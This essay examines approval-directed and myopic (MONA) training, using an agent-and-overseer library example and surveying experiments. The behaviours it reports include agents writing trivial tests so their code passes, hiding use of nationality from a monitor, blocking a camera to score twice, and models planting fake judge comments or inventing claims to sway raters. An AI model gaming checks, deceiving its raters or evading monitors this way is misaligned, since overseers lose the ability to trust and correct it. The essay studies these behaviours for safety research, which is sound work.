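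One defence is to keep each step small. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, one of MONA's developers, argued that an agent has far fewer ways to trick an overseer in one step than in ten. Over many steps, the agent can also move gradually into situations that people don't understand, where they may trust a numerical score more than their own judgement.

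### When Hugh enters the rating later

Hugh might rate an action only after Arthur has taken it, so the action could change Hugh's mind before he rates it. Christiano described such a design in *Approval directed agents*. Arthur chooses each action in the usual way and records what it observes next. Hugh can enter a rating for any action at any step, including actions Arthur didn't take, and Arthur learns from these examples.

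A clever Arthur will eventually realise that its rating is whatever Hugh later enters. Christiano thought Arthur would still make no effort to influence what Hugh enters, unlike AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent. In a later discussion, he explained that Arthur's decision can affect its rating by determining which action it takes or by changing how Hugh rates actions. A version of AIXI that looks only one step ahead would care about both effects, whereas Arthur would care only about the first.

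A reader tested this claim by imagining an argument that would convert Hugh to an alien set of values and make him rate Arthur highly. Suppose Hugh would rate showing him the argument at 0 now but at 1 after reading it, and would rate an ordinary report at 0.6 in either case. One-step AIXI shows him the argument because it predicts that he will then rate this at 1.

Arthur instead estimates the rating for each action without assuming that it will take that action. If Arthur thinks there is a 10% chance that it will show Hugh the argument, it also thinks there is a 10% chance that Hugh will have read the argument by the time he enters his ratings. The expected rating for showing it is therefore 0.1, and Arthur writes the report.

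But if Arthur thinks there is a 90% chance that it will show Hugh the argument, the expected rating is 0.9, so Arthur shows it. Both predictions tend to be self-fulfilling. Christiano acknowledged that Arthur's estimates depend on predictions of its own behaviour, because what Hugh says later depends on what Arthur does now. Arthur isn't trying to change Hugh in either case, but it may still do so.

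It also matters which actions Hugh rates. If he rates only the actions that Arthur has taken, every rating for showing him the argument will come after he has read it. Arthur will learn to expect a rating of 1 for this action and will behave like one-step AIXI. Christiano thought the design was much better than AIXI and worth developing, but he wouldn't want to use it when the stakes were high.

### Decoupled approval

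In 2020, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed a method called decoupled approval for training agents that can tamper with their own feedback. The agent takes one action, but the overseer rates another, which the system picks separately from among those the agent might have taken in the same situation. If the action taken corrupts the rating, the corrupted rating doesn't reward that action in particular.

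Suppose Arthur is equally likely to do the library's accounts or tamper with the rating system. Hugh's honest ratings are 1 for the accounts and −1 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating the system records. If Hugh rates the action Arthur took, tampering gets 9 and the accounts get 1, so training makes Arthur more likely to tamper.

With decoupled approval, Arthur has tampered half the time, regardless of which action Hugh is rating. This adds an average of 5 to both ratings, so the accounts still get the higher average rating.

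| Action | Honest rating | Average if Hugh rates the action taken | Average with decoupled approval | Average with decoupled approval if tampering raises only its own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the accounts | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Tampering | −1 | 9 | 4 | 4 |

The last column shows a weakness of the method. Arthur still learns to tamper if tampering raises only its own rating. A fault in the rating system might raise every score equally, but a persuasive argument can change Hugh's mind about just one thing. The argument that converts him to alien values might also convince him that showing it to him was right, without changing his view of accounting.

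Hugh also has to rate actions that nobody has taken. He can't observe their results, so decoupled approval relies on his foresight. Farquhar and colleagues consider decoupled approval similar to MONA because both try to guide an agent's influence on the future without using the agent's future rewards, but they think decoupled approval requires stronger assumptions.

### Preparing for higher ratings later

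Arthur might also accept a lower rating now to make Hugh more generous later. Suppose it can spend Monday either doing useful work, which Hugh rates 6, or rearranging Hugh's screen to show mostly good news, which he rates 4 because it seems pointless. On Tuesday and Wednesday, Arthur does useful work, which Hugh rates 6 each day with the old screen and 9 with the new one.

| Days that count when training Monday's action | Total if Arthur works on Monday | Total if Arthur rearranges the screen |
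|---|---|---|
| Monday only | 6 | 4 |
| Monday and Tuesday | 12 | 13 |
| All three days | 18 | 22 |

One-step training favours useful work on Monday because later ratings do not affect what Arthur learns about Monday's action. If training counts even one more day's ratings, Arthur does better by rearranging the screen.

Farquhar and colleagues expressed this difference using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The diagrams also mark the agent's decision and the scores it tries to maximise. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could score higher by controlling that variable directly. Tom Everitt and colleagues had earlier proved that a diagram with a single decision allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to one of the scores.

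In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, Arthur's action affects the current state. Each state affects the reward at that step and the next state, until the episode ends. All these rewards count towards Arthur's score, so there is a path from its action through every later state to a reward.

In the MONA diagram, the same states follow the action, but the only scores that count are the immediate reward for how well the action did and the overseer's far-sighted rating of it. Both depend on the current state, and no arrows lead to them from later states.

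In Theorem 3.1, Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has a control incentive over the current state, the immediate reward and the current far-sighted rating, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has one over all current and later states and rewards. In the example, a MONA agent has a reason to make Hugh think on Monday that the new screen is useful, but no reason to care how generous he will be on Tuesday. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the person rating it, for instance by making them expect good results.

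The theorem applies only if the diagram is accurate, and it covers only incentives. An agent can set up a long-term scheme without an incentive to do so. Suppose Hugh rates the rearrangement 7 because he likes tidy screens. Arthur will then rearrange the screen and receive higher ratings for the rest of the week, even though it never planned to raise them. Farquhar and colleagues give this kind of accident as one reason they can't prove that short-sighted training rules out long-term reward hacking. They consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for long-term schemes.

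They also note that a model may pursue schemes that its training did not reward if developers give it a lasting character. The theorem therefore does not rule out an agent that has acquired a goal of its own that gives it reason to influence Hugh.

Ngo agreed in 2020 that the two kinds of training could differ if an agent were able to tamper with its scores. An ordinary agent would have a reason to look for chances to tamper, while a one-step agent might learn to tamper when a chance arose but shouldn't systematically look for one. He doubted that this difference mattered much in practice, because he expected that, with basic precautions, an agent would be very unlikely to find a way into its training code by accident. He thought an agent that did find a way in would probably already want to tamper, and that designers should prevent that intention from arising.

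This reply is weaker when an agent helps produce its own evaluation as part of its job. For example, a coding agent that writes the tests for its own programs can make those tests too easy without breaking into anything.

Demski accepted that an agent that considers only Hugh's rating of each action gains nothing from building things that would help it fool him later. But he noted that this no longer holds if the agent learns to copy a planner that seeks approval over many steps. Such a planner might rearrange the screen to gain approval later, and the agent would learn to do the same. The protection from one-step training therefore also depends on how the scores are produced.

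### Rating actions after the whole episode

In one-step training, Hugh can rate an action after he sees its results. Shah suggested that people could watch a whole episode and then rate each action separately. Ngo called this "semi-myopia" because each action is reinforced only by its own rating, but that rating reflects what happened afterwards.

Hindsight can help the overseer rate actions. Suppose Arthur emails a possible donor. If Hugh rates the email at once, he has to guess how the donor will respond, but if he waits for the reply, he has much better evidence. Ngo also thought that later behaviour could expose manipulation. If an agent's plan changes sharply when the overseer starts paying closer attention, that suggests the earlier plan was manipulative, and the overseer can give it a low rating.

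But hindsight also gives Arthur a reason to influence Hugh over several steps. In the earlier example, Hugh might look back at the week on Wednesday evening and conclude that it has gone very well. If he gives the new screen some of the credit, he might rate the rearrangement 8, higher than the 6 he would give useful work. Arthur will then learn to rearrange the screen, even though training counts only one rating for each action.

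In the general problem Ngo described, an agent takes a series of actions that convinces its overseer that the final situation is wonderful. If the overseer then looks back and rates every action highly, training reinforces all of them. Ordinary training would have a similar effect if the overseer gave a high reward only at the end. In both cases the earlier actions get credit for the misleading result, but in one-step training the overseer assigns that credit himself.

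Shah agreed that if the concern is manipulation over N actions, the overseer should not wait for N actions before rating them. Ngo concluded that supporters could not claim that one-step training prevents such manipulation while also relying on the overseer watching whole episodes to make the training competitive.

Shah later helped develop MONA, which does not let ratings depend on an action's observed consequences. If the overseer rates an action after seeing its consequences, the causal diagram gains an arrow from later states to the current rating, and the agent again has a control incentive over those states. Farquhar and colleagues also found in an experiment that multi-step reward hacking returned when the ratings depended on outcomes.

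### Swaying the overseer's forecasts

Ngo argued that rating actions in advance might not solve the problem either. His example is an AI novelist trained to write bestsellers one paragraph at a time. Its designers hope a single paragraph is too short to manipulate anyone, but the novelist plans a whole book that is entertaining and full of pro-AI propaganda.

To judge how good a start the first paragraph is, the supervisor predicts the paragraphs to come. Reading the propaganda in that prediction influences the supervisor to rate the first paragraph slightly higher than it would have otherwise. Training then strengthens whatever thinking produced the paragraph, including the plan to manipulate the supervisor, even though the supervisor has not yet seen any of the actual propaganda.

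One possible answer is that the supervisor could predict that the book will contain propaganda without working out exactly what it will say. Ngo replied that the propaganda might be part of what makes the book sell. To find out, the supervisor would have to examine the propaganda closely enough to understand its effects. He also noted that if supervisors could already tell which passages would manipulate them, there would be less need for one-step training.

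He presented supporters of one-step training with a dilemma. If the supervisor's forecasts are detailed enough to include the manipulation, the manipulation can affect the ratings. If they aren't, the supervisor can't reward plans that depend on that much detail, so the agent will be less capable. The method would be safe and useful only if manipulation required more detailed forecasts than ordinary work does.

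Ngo thought the opposite was more likely, because engineering usually depends on exact details more than persuasion does. Suppose an agent is building a rocket in a simulation. To rate its early work on nuts and bolts, the supervisor has to know which ones the rocket will need months later. Ngo thought that anyone who could forecast well enough to supervise this work could probably also reproduce a manipulative argument.

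Working in stages could reduce how much detail Hugh has to imagine in advance. He could first rate a drawing of the rocket and later rate each bolt by whether it fits the approved drawing. A summary of a book chapter is also usually less persuasive than the chapter itself, so some forecasts may be detailed enough to guide a project without manipulating the forecaster. Working in stages helps less if a simple idea is persuasive even in summary, or if the drawing is too complicated for Hugh to understand.

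The example also combines two problems. If Hugh wants the book to sell and does not care whether it misleads readers, he may approve of the propaganda without being influenced by it. The problem is then his goals, which a more accurate forecast would not correct. If he does not want to mislead readers, he can give the propaganda a low rating, unless predicting it changes his mind first.

#### How likely is an agent to learn this?

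When Filan put Ngo's argument to Lindner, Lindner accepted that the best possible behaviour under one-step training could still include long-term manipulation. But he thought an agent was much less likely to learn it, because training makes gradual changes and reinforces only what already earns higher ratings. In his view, Ngo's example starts with an agent that is already planning ahead and trying to trick its supervisor, while MONA's developers were more concerned with whether training would produce such an agent.

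Filan replied with an admittedly unrealistic example that needs no such plan. An AI makes chemicals, and by chance one of them is slightly toxic to the brain and makes people feel good. Its overseer imagines taking the chemical, feeling woozy and giving it a thumbs up. This seems like a good result, so the overseer gives the AI a thumbs up now. Training then pushes the AI in small steps towards increasingly toxic chemicals. Lindner did not object to the reasoning, but said the important question was how often such a sequence would arise.

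Filan then said that an overseer would be most vulnerable when they foresee a high score that looks good but not what is wrong with how the agent would reach it. An overseer who does not foresee the score will not reward the steps leading to it, and one who foresees both the score and the bad way of reaching it will disapprove.

Lindner thought this was less likely than the other possibilities, because he found it hard to imagine someone predicting the future well without noticing how it would come about. He accepted that it could happen with a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Suppose Hugh asks a market whether the library will receive more donations and rates Arthur's plan by the answer. Some traders may realise that Arthur intends to mislead donors and bet that donations will rise, so Hugh sees a favourable forecast without learning of the deception.

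Filan suggested the same could happen when an AI sets up a company. An overseer may know that the company will try to make a profit but be unable to predict how. A rule against creating anything that pursues a goal would be hard to apply, because even asking a friend for help could count. Lindner replied that the overseer would be approving in advance anything that achieved the company's target. He said designers should avoid such ratings, but that his team had no general method for doing so.

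#### Judging the future by present standards

The chemical example depends on which version of the overseer judges the future. The overseer predicts that he will be pleased after taking the chemical and treats that as a reason to approve now. If he instead asked whether he currently wants to become woozy and easy to please, he would probably say no. Lindner similarly argued that someone who watched a simulation of themselves taking the chemical and then approving of it would be more sceptical than someone who had already taken it.

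Everitt and colleagues used this idea in an example about a system that recommends posts. If the system's score depends on how many posts people click, it can raise its score by changing their opinions. If the score instead comes from a prediction of what people would click given their original opinions, changing those opinions doesn't raise it. Farquhar and colleagues describe this second approach as a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment. It removes the incentive to change people's opinions only if the prediction leaves out any effect the posts have on those opinions.

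For Hugh, this would mean forecasting what will happen to the library and judging it by what he values today, even if he expects his opinions to change. Arthur would then gain nothing by making a future Hugh easier to please. This would not help if thinking about the future changed Hugh's values during the forecast, as happens to the supervisor in Ngo's example.

Hubinger argued that the problem does not arise in training where the novelist's score depends only on how closely its paragraph matches what the supervisor would have written, because nobody has to predict the effects of the novelist's work. Ngo thought this was a reasonable exception but did not expect such training to compete with other methods.

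### When Hugh wants to restrict later choices

Hugh's own goals may also lead him to approve of actions that influence him or others. This is an inference from how far-sighted ratings work, and it could happen without Arthur deceiving anyone or seeking higher ratings later.

In the earlier library example, Hugh rates spending the fund's money at 30 and investing it at 62. Suppose Arthur finds a third option, which is to put the money into a trust with a lock that nobody can undo. The trust provides no benefits now, but it gives the fund a 0.8 chance of surviving for 20 years. Hugh values survival at 100, so his rating is:

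Locking: 0 + 0.8 × 100 = 80

Arthur therefore locks the money away. Hugh can prevent this by rating the lock lower because it takes away his freedom to change course, but he has to lower the rating by more than 18 points. If he takes off 10, the lock still has the higher rating, 70 to 62.

The deduction he needs depends on how much the distant future counts in his ratings.

| How Hugh rates | Spending | Investing | Locking | What Arthur does | Deduction needed to stop the lock |
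|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only immediate benefits | 10 | 2 | 0 | Spends | None |
| Discounts later value by 10% a year | 12.4 | 9.3 | 9.7 | Spends | None |
| Discounts later value by 5% a year | 17.2 | 23.5 | 28.7 | Locks | More than 5.2 |
| Counts survival in full | 30 | 62 | 80 | Locks | More than 18 |
| Values survival at 1,000 | 210 | 602 | 800 | Locks | More than 198 |

One-step training makes no difference here. Arthur does not need to care that the lock will control Hugh next year, because Hugh's rating today already includes that advantage. Continuing to rate Arthur's actions does not help Hugh once the money is locked away, because no later action can release it.

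Whether Hugh approves of the lock depends partly on how he expects his opinions to change. Suppose he thinks he has a 30% chance of finding a much better use for the invested money, worth 150 to him. The value of investing is then 2 + 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 150 = 89, so he rates it above the lock without deducting anything for lost freedom.

Suppose instead that Hugh fears a 30% chance of giving in to pressure and wasting the money. Investing is then worth only 2 + 0.7 × 60, or 44, and the lock is worth 36 more. Hugh might even be pleased that Arthur had found a way to stop him from changing his mind. But if his fear is mistaken, he will have lost the chance to correct himself.

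The same reasoning applies to influence over other people. Hugh may want to prevent his successor from closing the library, so he might approve of Arthur putting restrictions in the library's constitution or lobbying the council to make closure illegal. His successor and the townspeople do not rate these actions, so their interests affect what Arthur does only if Hugh takes them into account. Hugh may have more reason to overrule them the more he cares about the distant future.

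Turner thought that choosing the action with the highest rating might lead to short-term manipulation but probably not to long-term power-seeking. The lock gives limited support to Ngo's view, from the dispute about berries, that far-sighted ratings can favour gaining control. Arthur gains nothing for itself, but Hugh's concern for the library gives Arthur a reason to take control away from everyone, including Hugh.

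### When Arthur has the wrong overseer

If the designers accidentally specify the wrong overseer, Arthur could have a reason to deceive Hugh even if Hugh never wants to be deceived. Christiano described a case in which the accidental overseer is intelligent and approves only of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, in order to keep its influence over Arthur.

Suppose this overseer wants the library's money for itself. It might rate stealing it at 0 today because Hugh would notice, but rate doing the accounts honestly at 1 because this earns his trust. Once Hugh stops checking the accounts, the overseer could rate the theft at 1. Arthur would behave well for years and then steal the money, just by taking the highest-rated action each time. One-step training would not prevent this, because the plan comes from the overseer's ratings.

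In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano thought problems of this kind were particularly likely when an agent learns from examples. Arthur might learn that its rating is whatever number appears in a certain file. If a thief gained access to that file, Arthur would start following the thief's wishes.

Even a correct description of Hugh might produce an overseer whose values differ from his. If Arthur predicts what Hugh would say after thinking for a very long time, that much thinking might change Hugh's priorities. Christiano suggested that Hugh might come to care less about the real world or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. To reduce this risk, designers could ask Arthur to predict what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions.

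Hugh can also approve of replacing himself as overseer. One reader of Christiano's essay worried that a manipulator could persuade Hugh to hand over control, which would be much easier than influencing each of his decisions. The reader suggested requiring an outside observer to approve any change, but admitted that a manipulator might also be able to influence several observers.

Christiano preferred to move gradually to more powerful overseers, because small changes are easier to predict and people can use increasingly capable assistants to check each one. But if Hugh relies on Arthur to assess his possible replacements, Arthur's advice is another action Hugh has to rate. If Hugh highly rates misleading advice about a candidate, he may choose an overseer who would never let him take control back.

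## What have experiments with far-sighted ratings found?

Experiments have found that one-step training on far-sighted ratings can prevent reward hacking that ordinary training on the same ratings produces. It failed to prevent reward hacking when the ratings came from outcomes instead of an overseer's forecasts. The main evidence is three small tests of MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Other researchers have since shown that a model readily learns to influence whatever rates it.

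MONA trains an agent to choose, in each state s, the action a with the highest sum:

immediate reward(s, a) + far-sighted rating(s, a)

The immediate reward is often 0 until the task is finished, so before then the agent relies mainly on the rating, which is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. To apply MONA, the researchers split each recorded episode into single steps, add the rating to each step's reward, and train the agent in the usual way.

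MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a bad plan earns a high total score only because two or more of its steps work together. In the two tests with language models, Farquhar and colleagues used the same scores for MONA and ordinary training. The only difference was whether the score for a later step could also reinforce an earlier one.

### Code that passes its author's own tests

In one experiment, the agent wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. This imitates a situation where a developer cannot fully check an AI's work and relies on the AI for part of the evaluation. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is much weaker than the models available in late 2026. It was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve its performance. They think this instruction subtly affected what the agent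 tried.

A second language model rated the tests from 0 to 1 for whether they were valid and correct, but had no instructions to check whether they covered the whole problem. The score for the agent's program was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for long code. The test rating counted a tenth as much as the program's score.

Suppose thorough tests receive a rating of 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8, which become 0.09 and 0.08 after weighting. If the agent's program would pass 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones, adding the pass rates gives totals of 0.79 and 1.08. Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because they make the next step easier. MONA compares only 0.09 with 0.08 when it trains the first step, so it favours the thorough tests.

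The researchers ran each method ten times with different random seeds. Ordinary training produced higher measured scores than MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests that the agent never saw. Agents tried the trick under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

The difference appeared gradually. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better code, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalising letters in each word of a text, it tested only single words, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. After about 500 steps, when asked to sort a list, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted. Its program returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted the list.

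This result depends partly on whether the rater favors thorough tests. Filan pointed out to Lindner that trivial tests can be correct, so a rater that checked only correctness would give them full marks. MONA training would then not favor thorough tests, and the outcome would depend on what the model happened to try first. Lindner thought the rater probably scored more thorough tests somewhat higher despite its instructions, and said his team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He considered this bias realistic, since a person who could not evaluate the tests properly might still find it odd to see the same test ten times.

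Both methods used the same rater, so its preference does not explain the difference between them. But the preference does suggest that MONA needs an overseer who rates the trick's first step at least slightly below an honest step, even if the overseer doesn't recognise the trick.

MONA did not stop the agent from cheating within a single step. Some programs listed the expected answer to each test. Lindner said this happened more often under ordinary training, though MONA's design gives no reason to expect that, and the penalty for long code helped suppress it.

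### Loan decisions

Another experiment tested whether an agent would use information that its overseer wanted it to ignore. The same model read a loan application, wrote a summary without the applicant's nationality, and then, seeing only the summary, accepted or rejected the loan. A monitoring model took points off the summary if it mentioned or hinted at nationality. The decision earned +1 if it matched the recorded correct answer and −1 otherwise.

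The researchers invented the applications and deliberately biased the answers. An applicant's cash flow, meaning whether income exceeded expenses, matched the correct answer 70% of the time, while nationality matched it every time. An agent that decided by cash flow alone could therefore earn at most:

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

In five runs of each method, MONA reached roughly this score and ordinary training exceeded it. The monitor barely penalized either agent. The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application and kept the same answer as correct. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, which showed that nationality was affecting its decisions despite the monitor. The MONA agent's score stayed about the same.

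The monitor seems to have mattered little. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent still used nationality without mentioning it. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before training. MONA's advantage in this test therefore probably came mostly from preventing the decision's score from reinforcing the summary, not from any guidance in the monitor's rating.

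The researchers also checked whether the ordinary agent's success required two steps. They gave its summaries to a separate, frozen model, which made the decisions instead. Early in training, the frozen model did almost as well as the agent. By the end, about half of the agent's score depended on the agent making the decisions itself. The agent had first found a trick that needed little coordination between its two steps, and later a better one that needed more.

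### A camera the agent can block

Two-step tasks are too short to show how an agent might work towards a hack over many actions, so the researchers also used a simple gridworld, usually four squares by four, in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The designers want the agent to push in only one box. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both.

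Suppose the honest route takes 10 steps and the dishonest one takes 25. The honest route earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and the dishonest one earns 2 − 0.25 = 1.75, so an agent that maximizes the sum of its rewards should block the camera.

For MONA, the researchers worked out the best behaviour under a scoring rule that rewarded the first box and penalised any others. They then rated each action by the score an agent behaving this way could expect to earn afterwards. The overseer therefore already knew how to do the job properly, which is much easier than supervising an agent that knows more than its overseer.

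In the main version, the researchers calculated the best action in every state, so the results did not depend on a neural network's training. The agent pushed in one box with one-step optimisation, but blocked the camera when the horizon was long enough. The researchers then trained neural networks ten times with each method and found the same difference.

The researchers tested whether MONA worked only because its ratings kept the agent from ever discovering the trick. They started with a network that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. The network stopped blocking the camera and learned to push in one box, in about as many steps as a new network needed. They ran this three times with similar results.

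This is the closest the MONA experiments come to testing what happens when an overseer changes his mind. New ratings replaced an established habit, as they might if Hugh began to rate Arthur's actions differently. But the researchers had to retrain the network to get this result. They did not test whether a trained agent would change its behaviour on learning that its overseer wanted something different, as an agent with a borrowed goal would. The agents in all three tests may have been following their overseer's wishes, or may just have picked up habits that the ratings favoured.

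Ordinary training does not always find a multi-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues built a test in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent could outbid the other in half of the auctions, so both could have profited by taking turns to win at very low prices. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce this arrangement and MONA to prevent it. The ordinary agents tried several ways of coordinating but eventually went back to bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did. The researchers thought the complicated training setup was the most likely reason, and left the test out of their main results.

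### When the overseer's forecasts are poor

The researchers used the camera test to study how accurate the ratings need to be. They added random errors to the ratings and varied the training horizon, which is normally one step in MONA.

As the horizon grew, the agent went from failing at the task, to doing it properly, to blocking the camera. With accurate ratings, a horizon of one was enough for good behaviour. With poor ratings, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, because it had to make up for the missing guidance by learning from later rewards. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a horizon at which the agent usually did the task without blocking the camera.

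Without any ratings, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it avoided the camera trick better than an agent with very inaccurate ratings. Such ratings can therefore be less safe than none, presumably because a random error sometimes makes a step towards the trick look useful.

The safe range of horizons also depended on how hard the trick was. In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, and the more it needed, the longer the training horizon could be without producing the trick. The researchers point out that designers of a real system would not know how many steps a hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously. The researchers could find a good horizon in the gridworld because they already knew which behaviour they wanted.

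A longer horizon can lower an agent's score. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91, the best possible total. An agent that looks two steps ahead scores −91, because it takes a path that looks better over two steps but turns out badly later.

The errors in the noise test were also random, so the test shows that an agent can cope with an erratic overseer, but it doesn't show whether an agent can cope with one who is consistently mistaken.

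### When the ratings come from outcomes

The most important result for far-sighted ratings comes from a change to the loan experiment. An overseer who struggles to predict an action's effects might prefer to run the rest of the task and see what happens. The researchers tried this by giving each of the agent's summaries to a frozen model, which made the loan decision. They then used the score for that decision as the summary's rating.

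Training still used only one score for each action, and the agent could not make arrangements with its future self because the frozen model now took the second step. But the agent quickly learned to influence the frozen model. When the researchers changed the applicants' nationalities, they found that nationality was affecting the decisions again.

A short training horizon was therefore not enough to prevent multi-step reward hacking. It also mattered whether the ratings were based on the overseer's predictions or on actual outcomes. An overseer who predicts what an action will lead to can reward only the benefits they expect, but a rating based on the actual outcome rewards anything that works, including plans the overseer did not foresee and would have rejected.

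In the library example, Hugh might rate a fundraising letter highly because he expects it to persuade donors honestly. If he instead sends the letter to a simulated donor and rates it by the size of the donation, Arthur can earn a high rating with a misleading letter that Hugh does not understand. Arthur would then be pursuing a larger donation instead of raising money honestly, as Hugh wants. Hugh's goals shape such a rating only through his choice of what to measure.

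The loan experiment supports the concern that rating actions after seeing their results brings back the incentive to manipulate. It does not show how often manipulation would happen in other tasks. The agent could also easily learn to exploit the frozen model's habits, and a more careful decision-maker might have been harder to influence.

### Ratings learned from examples

In the camera test, the overseer's ratings came from a calculation that already contained the right answer. A practical system would more likely have to learn its ratings from examples. Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, tested this case in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) by rebuilding the published software and adding several ways of producing ratings.

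He reran the version that calculates the best action in every state. For the neural networks, he took the original results from data the DeepMind team had released, so he confirmed what those data show but did not independently repeat the training.

For the learned ratings, Heath trained two simple models on examples of the agent's behaviour. One predicted the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted the chance that it belonged to the camera trick. The rating was the first number minus the second, so an action with a 0.7 chance of belonging to the intended behaviour and a 0.2 chance of belonging to the trick would be rated 0.5.

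| Training method | Blocked the camera to score twice | Behaved as intended | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1 million |
| MONA with ideal ratings | 0.0% | 99.9% | About 1 million |
| MONA with the best learned ratings | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The agent with learned ratings never used the trick, but it usually failed at the task too. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. His longest runs had only 3,072 training steps, while the original runs had more than 300 times as many, and he ran most versions only once. With more training, the agent might learn the task or learn to block the camera.

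Heath's method of learning ratings also requires someone to label examples of the trick, so it assumes that people can recognise it, whereas MONA's main attraction is that it might prevent hacks that nobody can recognise. His experiment shows that replacing an ideal overseer with a learned one is harder than the original results might suggest, but not whether the difficulty comes from the ratings or the short training.

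### Agents that learn to sway their raters

One-step training still leaves an agent with an incentive to make its current action look better than it is, and none of these experiments dealt with that incentive. Several experiments in 2026 show how strong it can be, although their raters judged answers or arguments and did not forecast long-range consequences.

The clearest example comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, including Shah (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses one model's judgements to train another. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems. A weaker frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the share of verdicts that called the answer correct became the reward. The researchers did not use the correct answers in this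 training, but they knew them and could see when the judge was wrong.

In three runs, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy improved and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less reliable. The model learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed, and insert comments that seemed to come from the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

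The model received one rating for each whole solution it wrote, so limiting training to a single step would not have helped. The tricks also carried over to new problems. Kenton and colleagues found that learning to convince the judge generalised more easily than learning to solve the problems correctly. They suggest that a judge may make the same mistakes on many questions, while each question needs its own mathematics. If so, an agent that finds a weakness in Hugh's judgement while working on the library's accounts might be able to use it in many other decisions.

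The researchers reduced the problem by adding a critic, which earned a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The same model played both roles. This kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. But without a length limit, the critic learned to win by writing long criticisms that swayed the judge. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic often invented quotations or errors, even with a limit.

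A more capable rater does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models using judges that reasoned before scoring. The models learned to earn high scores by deceiving these judges, and the same deception worked on stronger judges not used in training. One small model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark, according to an AI judge. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that a high score from an independent judge may reflect a weakness the judges share.

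#### Rewarding persuasion directly

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, made changing a listener's mind the explicit goal. They used records of criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. One model, acting as the prosecutor, had three turns to persuade another model, acting as a juror, to convict. The prosecutor was supposed to rely on a fixed list of evidence. Its reward was the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

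A small model called Qwen3-4B initially raised a sceptical juror's probability, which started at 0.1, by an average of 0.49. After 100 training steps, the average increase was 0.86, close to the maximum possible increase of 0.9. Over the same period, the number of claims the model made up rose from about one per trial to more than six. It also made up more claims in conversations about selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which it had not been trained on.

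Wei and colleagues found that honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in belief. But misrepresentation, pressure and false information were among the methods most strongly associated with such changes, and the reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion. The researchers got the best balance by combining guidance on acceptable methods, training on honest examples and penalties for dishonest ones. Training a model to detect made-up claims did not reliably make it more honest.

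When the researchers asked the model whether one of its false claims was true according to the evidence, it sometimes answered yes. Later versions made this mistake more often than earlier ones on the same claims. Training can therefore produce misleading behaviour even when the model does not identify its claims as false. An overseer who looks only for deliberate deception could miss this.

The experiment exaggerates the pressure on an approval-directed agent in one respect, because it rewarded only persuasion. Hugh would normally rate Arthur's work for its quality and mark down any lie he noticed, although he would probably notice fewer lies in forecasts of the distant future.

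#### Evidence from human raters

All of these raters were AI models, and the evidence about people is weaker. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. They argued that training on human feedback can make a model better at convincing people it is right when it is wrong, even if its developers do not intend this.

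In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking, and might explain much of the evidence. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claim. On the ICLR Blogposts site, they add that they dispute the evidence that this particular training led models to mislead people, but not the general point that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to do so.

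## How much foresight can ratings carry, and at what risk?

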